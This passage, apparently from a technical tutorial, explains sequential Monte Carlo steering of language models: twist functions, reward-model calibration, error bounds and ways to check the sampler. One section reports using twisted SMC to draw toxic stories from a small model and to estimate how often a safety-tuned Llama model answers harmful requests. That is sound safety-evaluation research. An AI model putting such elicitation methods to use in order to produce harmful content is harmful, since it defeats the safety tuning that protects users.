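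The last choice is how much text to add between weight updates. Checking after every token catches errors early, but partial answers of equal length may have reached different stages. In the five-letter example, a sampler that compares "fixed mortg" with "debt" may copy "fixed mortg", a dead end that stops mid-word. Comparing particles at the ends of words would avoid this. For Python, Loula and colleagues extend each particle until it completes a line. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses blocks of 64 tokens for code, which can be tested in small pieces. It uses blocks of 512 for mathematics and science, where the scoring models need a longer stretch of reasoning.

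### Signs of failure

Sometimes every weight falls to zero, and resampling is impossible because there is no valid particle left to copy. If the A/B sampler draws its second token without a mask, each particle fails with probability 0.74, and all ten fail in about 5% of runs. If only one answer in a thousand satisfied the rule, ten unguided particles would all fail 99% of the time. The program should report the failure, or start again with more particles or a better proposal. If it restarts and ignores the failed runs, its estimate of Z is too high on average (0.273 instead of 0.26 for the A/B sampler). Counting each failed run as an estimate of zero removes this bias.

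The loss of ancestors is harder to notice because ordinary resampling makes all the weights equal, so the ESS equals N even if every particle is a copy of the same one. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore also count how many of the original particles still have descendants, and how many distinct answers remain at the end. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, systematic resampling with 32 particles left an average of 13.0 distinct answers from one model, and chopthin left 15.2. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026) describes how ESS can also miss the loss of ancestors in diffusion language models, which refine a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right.

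The surviving particles can all descend from a single ancestor even when the sampler is working. If nearly all good answers open with the same words, the survivors should share that opening. Repeating the run helps to distinguish this from failure, since very different openings across runs suggest that chance decided which one survived.

The sampler can also drop good answers that score poorly at first. Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, studied samplers guided by a process reward model, a trained model that scores the steps of an unfinished answer. They repeatedly completed partial solutions of 1,000 tokens to estimate how often each led to a correct answer. The reward model's scores were consistently too high. Early differences between scores then had too much influence, and the sampler dropped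 solutions that might have succeeded. A low ESS in the first steps is a warning sign, and it was associated with lower accuracy in their experiments.

Their remedy flattens the resampling probabilities during the first half of the run whenever the ESS falls to N/2 or below. With a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy over runs of 2 to 32 particles rose from 19.8% to 25.1% on the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, but fell from 21.6% to 21.0% on the 2024 problems. Flattening also moves the sampler away from its target unless each surviving particle carries a compensating weight.

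*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) preserves early variety among the particles without changing the final target. That target is the base model's distribution raised to a power α, which concentrates probability on answers that are already likely. Applying the full power from the first token would make the weights uneven at once, so the sampler starts with a power of 1 and raises it gradually. At each increase, it multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of its text so far, raised to the size of the increase. By the end, these corrections together apply the full power. Neither remedy gives the sampler information about the rest of the answer, which learned lookahead is meant to provide.

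### Rejuvenating the particles

Metropolis–Hastings rejuvenation can restore some of the variety that resampling removes. The sampler takes a particle x, proposes an altered version x′, and accepts the change with probability

min( 1, [γ(x′) · Q(x | x′)] / [γ(x) · Q(x′ | x)] )

Here γ(x) is p₀(x) · Φ(x), the target without its normalising constant Z, and Q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. The formula does not require Z.

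If the sampler rewrites both tokens of an A/B answer using the mask, the acceptance ratio reduces to the ratio of the two importance weights. The sampler always accepts a change from A to B, because 0.9/0.1 is more than 1, and accepts a change from B to A one time in nine. If the particles already follow the target, A's become B's at a rate of 0.31 × 0.2, and B's become A's at a rate of 0.69 × 0.8 × 1/9. Both rates are about 0.06, so individual particles change but the shares of A and B stay the same. The move can also bring back an A after resampling has eliminated them all.

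Rewriting a long answer from the beginning takes as much computation as generating a new one, so Markovic-Voronov and colleagues rewrite only the last block, and only for duplicates with low rewards. This adds variety at the end of the text but cannot recover an opening lost several blocks earlier. They also use different targets for the weights and for acceptance, so the balance in the A/B example does not hold for their whole algorithm. With 16 particles and a 7-billion-parameter model, the method solved 87.8% of the programming problems in HumanEval, against 78.7% for plain reward-guided SMC. The plain version lacked both rejuvenation and lookahead, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

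### What the sampler needs from its setting

Resampling requires the program to copy partial runs, which is fairly easy for text. The program copies the tokens and the cache, which stores intermediate results so that the network does not have to reprocess earlier text. Lew and colleagues keep a single cache in the form of a tree, so that particles with the same opening share the stored results for that opening.

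An agent's run also includes the state of the world it acts on, such as files, databases or a shopping basket. Copying only the conversation would leave the agent with a record that no longer matches its surroundings. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) therefore saves both the environment and the agent's context before each action. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that can save an agent's state and start several branches from it. In a test, an agent that could return to saved points scored 15 times as high in Mario as it did without them, and 1.4 times as high in Flappy Bird and Minecraft. The agent chose its own restore points and did not use SMC, but a particle filter needs the same ability to save and branch.

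Many real actions cannot be undone by restoring a saved state. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which software can always cut back, from its effects on the world, which may be irreversible or may only be compensated for. If ten particles each send an email, resampling can delete nine of the particles, but all ten emails have been sent. The sampler therefore has to work in a simulation or delay every irreversible action until it has chosen a single run. If it delays them, the potential cannot depend on the results of those actions.

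Masking and prompt intersection also need the base model's token probabilities. Hwang and colleagues say that full probabilities are generally unavailable for models sold through an API. Their method avoids the problem by using the model itself as the proposal, so the first ratio in the incremental weight is 1. Even an API that provides probabilities may keep no state between calls. Lew and colleagues point out that the program would then need a separate call for every token, each resending the growing text. Ten particles of 500 tokens would take 5,000 calls.

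Reinforcement learning also needs many attempts, but these happen during training, where a developer can use a simulation. The fine-tuned agent can then act in the real world without copies of its environment. An SMC-steered agent needs an environment that can be copied every time someone uses the agent, so sampling is a poor substitute for fine-tuning in tasks where actions have immediate and lasting effects.

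## Predicting how a partial answer will end

The incremental weight compares a text's score before and after its newest token, so computing it requires scores for unfinished answers. A grammar can supply them, because a syntax error halfway through a query rules out every completion. Many other potentials can score only finished text, such as a verifier that needs a final result or a unit test, which usually needs a complete function. If the program gives every unfinished answer a score of 1 and draws tokens from the base model, all the weights stay equal until the last token. Resampling then cannot favor the more promising partial answers, and SMC reduces to importance sampling.

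Zhao and colleagues faced this problem when trying to generate stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. The base model writes such stories so rarely that rejection sampling can take hundreds of thousands of attempts, and importance sampling from the base model generally found none. They used twisted SMC, in which a twist function takes a partial answer and estimates the expected potential of the completed one.

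### The expected final potential

The twist of a partial answer, ψ(x_{≤t}), takes the place of the missing score, so the second ratio in the incremental weight becomes ψ(x_{≤t}) / ψ(x_{<t}). The empty answer has a twist of 1, and at the last token the true potential Φ(x) replaces ψ(x_{≤t}). Like other scores for partial answers, the twists cancel over a whole answer, so they affect which particles survive but not the target. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) adds the condition that twists before the last step be positive. A twist of zero would permanently eliminate a partial answer, even if it could still have ended well.

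With the best possible twist, the particles at each step follow the target's own distribution over openings. The probability of an opening under σ is the sum over all its completions:

σ(x_{≤t}) = p₀(x_{≤t}) · [ Σ p₀(x_{>t} | x_{≤t}) · Φ(x) ] / Z

The expression in square brackets is the optimal twist, ψ*(x_{≤t}). It is the average final potential when the base model completes the answer from this point. For a hard constraint, it is the chance that the completed answer satisfies the rule. In the A/B example, that chance is 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. Only ratios between twists matter, so any constant multiple of ψ* works equally well.

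Grouping the completions by their next token gives a one-step recursion:

ψ*(x_{≤t}) = Σ p₀(x_{t+1} | x_{≤t}) · ψ*(x_{≤t+1})

The sum is over the vocabulary. For the empty answer, it equals Z, which is 0.26 in the example. An optimal twist therefore stays the same on average when the base model adds a token, though it rises for some tokens and falls for others.

Reinforcement learning uses the same quantity on a logarithmic scale. If the potential is exp(r(x)/β), setting V = β · log ψ* turns the recursion into

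V(x_{≤t}) = β · log Σ p₀(x_{t+1} | x_{≤t}) · exp( V(x_{≤t+1}) / β )

This is a soft Bellman equation, and V is a soft value function. An ordinary value function takes the average or the maximum of the rewards that may follow, while a soft value lies between the two. In the earlier example with rewards of 0 and 2.2, the average reward under the base model is 0.22. The soft value is 0.59 when β is 1 and 1.10 when β is 0.5. This soft value equals β · log Z, the highest value that the penalised objective J can reach. Likewise, the soft value of a partial answer is the highest value that J can reach on the rest of the answer. PPO also trains a value network, which Zhao and colleagues compare to a twist.

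### Drawing tokens with the twist

A twist can also improve the proposal. The twist-induced proposal draws each token with probability proportional to

p₀(x_t | x_{<t}) · ψ(x_{≤t})

Zhao and colleagues prove that, for a given twist, this proposal minimizes the variance of the next incremental weight. In the A/B example, the exact twists give A a score of 0.08 and B 0.18, so the proposal starts 31% of answers with A, as the target does. If the sampler then masks the second token, every particle ends with a weight of 0.26, and resampling is unnecessary.

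Suppose that the twists are wrong, at 0.3 for A and 0.6 for B. The scores become 0.24 and 0.12, so the proposal picks A two-thirds of the time. The first incremental weight is their sum, 0.36, for every particle. At the second token, the true chance of an allowed ending replaces the estimate. The weight becomes 0.36 × 0.1/0.3 = 0.12 after A and 0.36 × 0.9/0.6 = 0.54 after B. The average is still

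2/3 × 0.12 + 1/3 × 0.54 = 0.26

and A holds 0.08/0.26, or 31%, of the total weight.

| Twists for A and B | Share of A in the proposal | Final weights for A and B | Average weight | Typical ESS of ten particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.10 and 0.90 | 0.26 | 4.0 |
| Wrong: 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.12 and 0.54 | 0.26 | 6.3 |
| Exact: 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.26 and 0.26 | 0.26 | 10 |

A wrong twist therefore reduces efficiency, sometimes severely, but leaves the target unchanged. For example, swapping the exact twists would make the proposal pick A 97% of the time, and about three in four runs with ten particles would contain no B. The average weight would still be right over many runs, but most single runs would give a badly wrong answer.

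On the toxic stories, resampling with learned twists came close to the target even when the base model was the proposal, but it needed many particles. The twist-induced proposal needed orders of magnitude fewer, and adding resampling to it made no visible difference.

This proposal requires a twist for every token in the vocabulary, so Zhao and colleagues design the twist network to output all of them at once. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that each token can still take two forward passes, one for the base model's probabilities and one for the twist. At the last token, running a separate reward model on every possible ending would be too slow, so the proposal uses an approximation, and the final weight corrects for it.

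### Training a twist network

Summing over every completion is intractable, so in practice the twist is an approximation, usually a neural network. Methods for training it differ mainly in the text they use.

Contrastive twist learning, Zhao and colleagues' own method, compares two distributions over partial answers. One is the target's distribution σ(x_{≤t}). The other, π(x_{≤t}), is proportional to p₀(x_{≤t}) · ψ(x_{≤t}) with the current twist. Training minimises KL(σ ‖ π), added up over all lengths t, and each update moves the network's weights in the direction

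E_σ[ ∇ log ψ(x_{≤t}) ] − E_π[ ∇ log ψ(x_{≤t}) ]

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to those weights. The first term raises the twist on openings from the target, and the second lowers it on openings that the current twist favours. With twists of 0.3 and 0.6, A makes up 31% of the target and 67% of π, so the update lowers log ψ for A and raises it for B. It stops when the two shares agree, which happens at any twists in the ratio 1 to 9. Zhao and colleagues chose this direction of the divergence because it penalises a twist for neglecting openings that the target contains, which the sampler would otherwise prune.

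Estimating the first term requires samples from the target, which the twist is meant to help produce. Rejection sampling can supply them if valid answers are common enough. Otherwise, the trainer runs the sampler with the current twist and weights the finished answers by their true potential.

SIXO trains a network to classify whether an opening was drawn from the target or from the base model. The best classifier outputs the logarithm of the opening's probability under the target divided by its probability under the base model, and that ratio is proportional to ψ*. In the example, the ratio is 0.31/0.80 = 0.38 for A and 0.69/0.20 = 3.46 for B, so the values for A and B are again 1 to 9.

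Soft Q-learning needs no target samples. It trains the network to satisfy the recursion by penalising the squared difference between log ψ(x_{≤t}) and the logarithm of the average twist one token later. At the end of the answer, it fits log ψ to log Φ. It can train on any text, but information about the ending has to pass back through the recursion one token at a time. Under a hard constraint, Φ can be zero, which has no logarithm, so a small positive value has to replace it.

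FUDGE (2021) learns directly from the endings. The base model completes many openings, a classifier or rule labels the completed answers, and the network learns to predict each label from the opening. This method is simple and estimates ψ* itself, including its scale. But if only one answer in ten thousand satisfies the rule, nearly all the labels are negative. Of these four methods, contrastive learning came closest to the target on two of three tasks in Zhao and colleagues' tests, and SIXO came closest on the third.

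All four methods train a network, so SMC steering avoids weight updates only in the base model. Someone must still choose training prompts, generate text, and fit the twist, and usually repeat this work when the potential or the base model changes. Using enough particles can correct training errors in the twist, whereas a fine-tuned model's errors pass directly into its answers. The two approaches can also be combined by using a fine-tuned model as the proposal and applying importance weights to move its answers closer to σ.

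### Learning in rounds

When the target lies far from the base model, the first round of training has few useful samples to learn from. One or two answers may carry almost all the weight, and fitting the twist to them would make the next round worse. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) limits how far each round can move. Each round runs the sampler with the current twist and computes each run's remaining weight. It then raises the weights to a power τ between 0 and 1, chosen so that the reweighted distribution stays within a set KL divergence of the current one, and trains the next twist to make the heavily weighted runs more probable.

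With the wrong twists of 0.3 and 0.6, the weights are 0.12 and 0.54. Using them in full would move A's share from 67% to the correct 31% in one step. With τ = 0.5, the weights become their square roots, 0.35 and 0.73, and A's share moves to 49%. The smaller step has little benefit in this example, which has only two openings and exact weights, but when weights are estimated from samples, it prevents a few lucky samples from determining the whole update.

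Wang and colleagues tested the method on a diffusion language model, using a small network as the twist. Three rounds of 16 particles reduced perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to another model, to 29.8. An SMC method without learned twists reached 36.7 with 48 particles. A score for grammatical acceptability rose from 0.39 to 0.73, although only the new method's reward included that score. The text became less varied, as the proportion of distinct word pairs fell from 0.83 to 0.77.

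### Process reward models and rollouts

Many developers already have a process reward model, which is close to a twist. If its score is the probability of eventual success, it estimates ψ* for a verifier that returns 1 or 0. *FunPRM* (2026) describes a popular way to produce the training labels, in which the base model completes each partial solution K times and the label is the fraction of completions with the right answer.

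These labels are noisy. If the true chance of success is 0.1, 16 completions will all fail 19% of the time, making the label zero. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) proposes a model that outputs both an estimated chance of success and a measure of how reliable that estimate is.

Other process reward models learn from labels from people or language models that mark whether each step is correct. A step's correctness differs from the base model's chance of finishing the problem, because the model may be unable to finish even after a correct step.

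When a sampler uses the scores as twists, they enter as ratios and cancel, but Giannone and colleagues' target multiplies the scores of all the steps. Ten steps that each score 0.9 together contribute a factor of 0.35, and twenty contribute 0.12, so this target penalises longer solutions even when every step is good.

Rollouts require no training. The sampler completes each partial answer J times with the base model and uses the average final potential as the twist. The estimate is unbiased but takes a lot of compute. For an answer of six blocks of 512 tokens, two completions after each of the first five blocks add 15,360 tokens per particle, five times the length of the answer.

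With few rollouts, a hard constraint can also eliminate viable particles, because the twist is zero when every rollout fails. Two completions both fail 81% of the time after A, but only 1% of the time after B. A's share of the surviving weight would then average about 8% instead of 31%, however many particles the sampler used. Adding a small constant to every estimate keeps the twists positive and removes this bias.

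Markovic-Voronov and colleagues reduce computation by using rollouts only in the rejuvenation step, to compare the old and new versions of a particle. They use two rollouts and stop them after a set number of blocks. On 82 HumanEval problems, the version with both lookahead and rejuvenation kept improving as they added particles, reaching 94% solved at about 144,000 tokens per problem. The version with neither stopped improving at 73%.

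Giannone and colleagues generate one look-ahead step for each particle, score it with the process reward model, multiply the particle's resampling weight by that score, and then discard the step. The sampler would have to divide this factor out after resampling to leave the target unchanged. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026), which deals with diffusion models, instead trains a twist in advance to avoid repeated simulation.

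### How accurate a twist must be

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, measure the quality of a twist by how badly it violates the one-step recursion. They call this the Bellman error. It is at most ε if, for every partial answer,

1/(1 + ε) ≤ ψ(x_{≤t}) / E[ ψ(x_{≤t+1}) ] ≤ 1 + ε

where the average is over the base model's next step. For the wrong twists in the A/B example, the estimate after A is 0.3 and the true average one step later is 0.1, a factor of 3. After B the factor is 1.5. The larger one counts, so ε is 2.

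The lower bounds apply to any sampler that can only draw steps from the base model and query the twist on partial answers. If all that is known about the twist's accuracy is that a single step never changes the twist by more than a factor of L, the worst-case time needed to get even roughly close to the target grows at least as fast as L^(2T/3), where T is the number of steps. The proof uses a target with most of its probability in a small set of paths, which the sampler can find only by trying them. If the Bellman error is bounded by ε, the lower bound falls to (1 + ε)^(2T/3). For 100 steps, this factor is about 10²⁰ when ε is 1, 575 when ε is 0.1, and 2 when ε is 0.01.

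The running time stops growing exponentially once ε shrinks in proportion to 1/T. SMC with the base model as its proposal then needs time of order L⁶T²/δ, where δ is the permitted total variation distance from the target, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of answers. This guarantee is loose. With L = 2, T = 100, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 12 million particles, while a typical experiment uses a few dozen. The guarantee also excludes hard constraints, because it assumes that each step changes the score by at most a factor of L, and breaking a rule reduces the score to zero.

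Many guided decoding methods draw each token from the twist-induced proposal but keep only one partial answer. Zhu and Lu show that this single-particle guidance can be off by up to 2Tε in total variation, and that it cannot reach arbitrary accuracy unless the twist is perfect. In the A/B example, it would start two-thirds of answers with A however long it ran, because there are no other particles to compare the single particle's weight with. Masking is single-particle guidance with a twist of 1 for every opening that the mask allows.

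More particles or repeated attempts can remove this bias. Zhu and Lu generate a new guided answer, then use a Metropolis–Hastings test to decide whether it replaces the old one. When ε is of order 1/T, the number of attempts grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, whereas their bound for SMC grows with 1/δ. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) describes another correction, a sampler called VGB that sometimes deletes its latest token and tries again. The computation it needs grows with the square of the answer's length.

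A bound on the worst partial answer is hard to satisfy because a single bad estimate violates it. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an average instead. It compares the distribution over partial answers implied by the twist with the target distribution, using the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative error. If that divergence is bounded at every step, and no single step multiplies the true chance of success by more than a constant, the sampling error is at most of order H/√N, where H is the number of steps.

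Even with a perfect twist, plain SMC with the base model as its proposal needs a number of particles that grows at least as fast as √H, because each round of resampling adds random error. Golowich and colleagues avoid this by drawing candidate steps for each particle until one is accepted, with a probability based on the twist. This amounts to using the twist-induced proposal. With an imperfect twist, the number of particles must grow at least about as fast as log H for any particle method that decides which particles to keep without using scores from later steps.

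### Whether real reward models are accurate enough

The Bellman condition covers every possible partial answer, so nobody can check it directly for a language model. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) examined average accuracy by comparing the scores of leading process reward models with the success rates of actual completions. The scores were often too high, especially for weaker base models and harder problems. One reason is that the chance of success depends on which model will finish the solution, and the reward model does not receive that information.

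Their remedy is to generate completions with the intended base model and retrain the reward model's output layer to predict a range for the success rate. Best-of-N and beam search can work without this calibration because they use only the candidates' ranking. SMC uses the ratios of the scores, so a reward model that ranks every partial answer correctly can still give badly wrong weights.

More recent models also have sizeable errors. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports reducing the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed success rates, from 0.187 to 0.126. If the true chance of success is 0.2, an overestimate of 0.126 multiplies the twist by 1.6.

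How much this matters depends on when the error disappears, which calibration error does not measure. If the twist is three times too high at the start of a 100-step solution and the excess fades evenly, each step contributes a factor of about 1.011, and ε is close to 1/T. If the whole excess remains until a verifier checks the final answer, the last step alone makes ε equal to 2.

Golowich and colleagues tested whether an inaccurate twist predicts poor sampling. They first used a task where they could compute the exact twist: a small model given one prompt had to imitate the same model given another. Sampling error grew as they distorted the twist further. They then took ten problems from MATH500 and varied how sharply a 7-billion-parameter process reward model separated good partial solutions from bad ones. Here a larger divergence from the correct distribution often went with higher accuracy.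 They suspect that sharper scores remove more wrong solutions but also some correct ones. Losing correct solutions does not lower accuracy on a mathematics benchmark, where one is enough, but it would matter when the target is meant to preserve the base model's variety.

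## Checking what the sampler has achieved

A benchmark score can't show that a sampler has reached its target distribution, because the sampler may return correct answers but lose most of the variety among them. "The sampler works" can mean four different things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Assurance | Does SMC steering give it? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Every returned answer passes a hard check | Yes, with any number of particles | A correct checker, and a program that returns nothing when every particle fails |
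| The output distribution approaches the target as N grows | Yes, in the limit | A proposal that can produce every answer the target allows, and twists that stay positive for all of their openings |
| Someone can measure the remaining distance from the target | Sometimes | Usually, exact samples from the target |
| The target expresses what people want | No | The choice of potential and base model |

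### When no particle passes

The program picks the returned answer in proportion to the final weights, so it never picks one with a weight of zero. This holds even with two particles and a badly trained twist. A fine-tuned model can offer the same guarantee if a program checks each answer and withholds the failures. The advantage of SMC steering is that it should have to withhold fewer answers.

If every particle fails, the program should report the failure. Returning the least bad particle or an unsteered answer would give up the only assurance that does not depend on N, which is that every returned answer follows the rules. The program should also limit retries, because none will succeed if the rules contradict each other. Failures do give some information about Z. If 1,000 independent unsteered answers all break the rule, Z is below 0.003 with 95% confidence.

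Adding a small constant to the potential can remove this assurance without anyone noticing. Zhao and colleagues added 10⁻¹⁶ to a potential of 0 or 1 so that they could take its logarithm. This is harmless for estimating Z, but in a sampler that serves users, a run in which every particle failed could end with equal tiny weights, and therefore a perfect ESS, even though the answer is invalid. A separate check on the finished text prevents this.

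### What the estimate of Z can tell

Convergence in the limit of many particles doesn't guarantee accuracy with ten. In the A/B example with a masked second token, 31% of answers under the target distribution start with A. If the sampler draws ten particles and picks one with probability proportional to its weight, 39% of its answers start with A, averaged over many runs. With 100 particles, the figure is 31.4%. These percentages are easy to calculate because there are only two openings. For real text, nobody can compute the probability that the sampler returns a given answer, because that would require summing over every set of particles it might have drawn.

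The estimate of Z offers an indirect measurement. If the sampler resamples after every token, the estimate is a product of averages:

Ẑ = ∏ₜ [ (1/N) · Σᵢ wₜ(i) ]

Here wₜ(i) is the incremental weight of particle i at step t. Ẑ is unbiased for any N and any positive twists. Since it is also never negative, the probability that it reaches ten times Z is at most one in ten. No similar bound applies to underestimates, because Ẑ can be far too low in 99 runs out of 100 if the remaining run is high enough to bring the average up to Z. A single Ẑ is therefore better evidence for a rough lower bound on Z than for an upper bound.

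### Bounds from both sides

Zhao and colleagues turn this estimate into two bounds:

E_run[log Ẑ] ≤ log Z ≤ E_planted[log Ẑ]

The lower bound is the average of log Ẑ over ordinary runs. It falls below log Z because underestimating Z lowers the logarithm more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it.

The upper bound comes from runs that contain a planted answer, which is an exact sample from the target. The sampler keeps at least one copy of this answer at every resampling step. The other N − 1 places evolve as usual and may also receive copies of it. Planting an exact sample has the same effect as choosing ordinary runs with probability proportional to their Ẑ, which makes overestimates more likely.

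With ten particles in the A/B example, the lower bound on log Z is −1.43, the upper bound is −1.27, and the true value is −1.35. These bounds place Z between 0.24 and 0.28, and its true value is 0.26.

The gaps also bound how far q, the distribution of the returned answer, is from the target σ. KL(q ‖ σ) is at most the gap below log Z, and KL(σ ‖ q) is at most the gap above it. In the example, the gaps are 0.083 and 0.076, while both true divergences are about 0.016, so the bounds are valid but loose at this N. With 100 particles, each gap shrinks to about 0.008.

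### How a run can miss a region and look healthy

The swapped twists from the A/B example, 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, show why the planted answer must come from the target itself. Most runs of ten particles with these twists contain no B. Every particle in such a run has a weight of 0.082, so the ESS is 10 and Ẑ is 0.082, which is less than a third of the true value, but the error can't be detected from the run itself.

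An exact sample from the target begins with B 69% of the time. Planting a sample that begins with B adds a particle with a weight of 6.66, which typically raises Ẑ from 0.082 to 0.74. This gap shows that the sampler missed the region of answers beginning with B. Planting one of the sampler's own answers would almost always add another A and leave Ẑ at 0.082.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) make the same point about ESS in general in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. When a proposal neglects part of the target distribution, the true divergence can be arbitrarily large while the observed ESS stays high, because the sampler hardly ever draws the answers that would have enormous weights.

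Planted runs can miss a region too. The chance that 20 exact samples include at least one from a given region is 64% if the region holds 5% of the target's probability, and only 18% if it holds 1%.

Obtaining exact samples is the greater difficulty. Rejection sampling can produce them, but prompts where it is practical hardly need SMC. The two-sided check is therefore easiest to run on easy prompts, and a small gap on those does not imply a small gap on hard ones, because each prompt has its own Z.

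### Toxic stories, reviews and missing text

Zhao and colleagues tested these tools in 2024 on models that were small even for that time. Their first experiment used a 33-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The target was the set of ten-token continuations of "Once upon a time, there was a" that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. They ran the sampler 20 times for each setting, planting a different exact sample each time for the upper bound.

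Importance sampling from the base model generally found no such story, so its lower bound stayed near −36, roughly the logarithm of the added 10⁻¹⁶. With learned twists and enough particles, the two bounds nearly met, which is the evidence for the earlier statement that twisted SMC came close to its target on this task.

The other experiments compared training methods. They all used graded potentials, because with a threshold there is no signal for training the twist until the sampler happens to draw a toxic story.

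- For toxic stories, the potential was the classifier's probability of toxicity, and each method wrote 20 tokens.
- For reviews, GPT-2 Medium continued the words "I bought this" for ten tokens, and the potential was a classifier's probability of a one-star rating.
- For infilling, each method wrote 15 tokens between a given beginning and a given ten-token ending, and the potential was the base model's probability of that ending.

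Four of the methods train twists. PPO and distributional policy gradient (DPG) train a proposal directly; PPO minimises KL(q ‖ σ) and DPG minimises KL(σ ‖ q). To keep the comparison fair, both train a network that adjusts the base model's token probabilities, as a twist does, instead of updating the base model.

Calculating the divergences requires log Z:

KL(q ‖ σ) = E_q[ log( q(x) / (p₀(x) · Φ(x)) ) ] + log Z

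KL(σ ‖ q) = E_σ[ log( p₀(x) · Φ(x) / q(x) ) ] − log Z

For toxicity and reviews, they estimated log Z as the midpoint between upper and lower bounds computed with 500 particles. They then averaged over 2,000 answers from q and 2,000 exact target samples. Collecting the exact toxic stories took several hours. An error in log Z would shift every method's result by the same amount, so it could not change the ranking. For infilling, they averaged over 2,000 different endings.

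| Method | Toxic stories: KL(q ‖ σ) | KL(σ ‖ q) | One-star reviews: KL(q ‖ σ) | KL(σ ‖ q) | Infilling: KL(q ‖ σ) | KL(σ ‖ q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twists | 1.11 | 1.07 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 23.93 | 8.87 |
| Soft Q-learning twists | 1.52 | 1.42 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 31.35 | 14.96 |
| SIXO twists | 1.71 | 1.98 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 20.34 | 7.43 |
| FUDGE twists | 3.24 | 2.00 | 1.01 | 0.77 | 60.93 | 19.85 |
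| DPG | 1.09 | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 13.27 | 4.90 |
| PPO | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.04 | 0.87 | 19.37 | 14.07 |

These figures describe single answers drawn from the trained proposals, without weights or resampling. They compare training methods but don't measure how close a full SMC run would come.

The two directions reveal different faults. KL(q ‖ σ) averages over the answers that the method produces, so it rises when the method produces answers that are unlikely under the target, but it is nearly insensitive to omissions. Suppose the target contains two equally common kinds of answer, and the method produces the second kind only once in a thousand answers. KL(q ‖ σ) is then 0.69, and it would be almost the same if the method never produced the second kind. KL(σ ‖ q) averages over answers drawn from the target. It is 2.8 in this case, rises to 6.2 if the method produces the second kind once in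 a million answers, and is infinite if it never does.

On toxic stories, PPO had the lowest divergence from the target in the direction that it minimises, but it did worse than DPG and contrastive twists in the direction that penalises omissions. This can happen when a method writes suitable stories but neglects some kinds that the target contains. DPG and contrastive twists had almost equal scores. On this task, the direction of the divergence seems to have mattered more than whether the method trained a proposal, as DPG does, or twists.

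PPO's results on reviews varied widely between training runs (1.04 ± 0.31 and 0.87 ± 0.20).

DPG clearly did best on infilling. Its KL(σ ‖ q) of 4.90 means that a typical target text was about 130 times less probable under DPG than under the target. The factor was about 7,000 for contrastive twists and over a million for PPO. For a given ending that began "others and make them feel safe", DPG produced the lead-in "Mia loved to help", whereas the contrastive twists produced "Mia liked to", which does not fit.

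DPG's advantage probably came from exact training samples, which are easy to generate for infilling. The base model writes 25 tokens, the last ten become the given ending, and the first 15 are then an exact sample from the target for that ending. This works only for endings the base model wrote itself, because an ending chosen by a user comes with no matching beginning. A separate test on toxic stories supports this explanation of DPG's advantage. With the same number of training samples, using exact ones lowered DPG's divergences from 2.35 and 2.48 to 1.51 and 1.50, but lowered those of contrastive twists only from 2.99 and 3.22 to 2.54 and 2.68.

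When the experimenters raised the toxicity classifier's probability to the tenth power, they had no exact samples and so no upper bound. They printed one story from this run, in which a girl who likes to suck her thumb gets it stuck in her shoe, cries, and goes to hospital for a bandage. The classifier gave the story an 88% probability of being toxic, probably because of words such as "suck", "hurt" and "scared". The story counts as a success for the sampler because the classifier rated it as toxic. Even a perfect measurement of the distance to the target would not have revealed the classifier's mistake, and fine-tuning has the same problem.

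### A later test on a larger model

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) reran twisted SMC while testing a rival method. For one TinyStories prompt, they generated about a million stories directly and found 13 toxic ones, a probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Twisted SMC's estimates averaged 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each. That average was close to the direct estimate, but the spread between runs was three times as large as the average, and one run in eight returned zero.

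They then estimated how often Llama-3.1-8B, a model that its developer had tuned for safety, gives a harmful answer to particular harmful requests:

| Type of request | Estimate from 10,000 direct samples | Twisted SMC with 1,024 samples, average of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 0.8% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0 |

All three estimates are too low, as expected when a sampler misses part of its target. For illegal goods, 1,024 ordinary samples would have contained two or three harmful answers on average, so the learned guidance did worse than no guidance. Careful tuning might have improved it, but a user without the direct samples would have had no reason to doubt the estimate of zero.

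The rival method, weighted ensemble sampling, also copies and drops partial answers but needs no trained twist. It groups partial answers by the model's internal activations, and later by their scores, then gives each group about the same number of particles while preserving the group's total weight. Its estimate for illegal goods was 0.31%.

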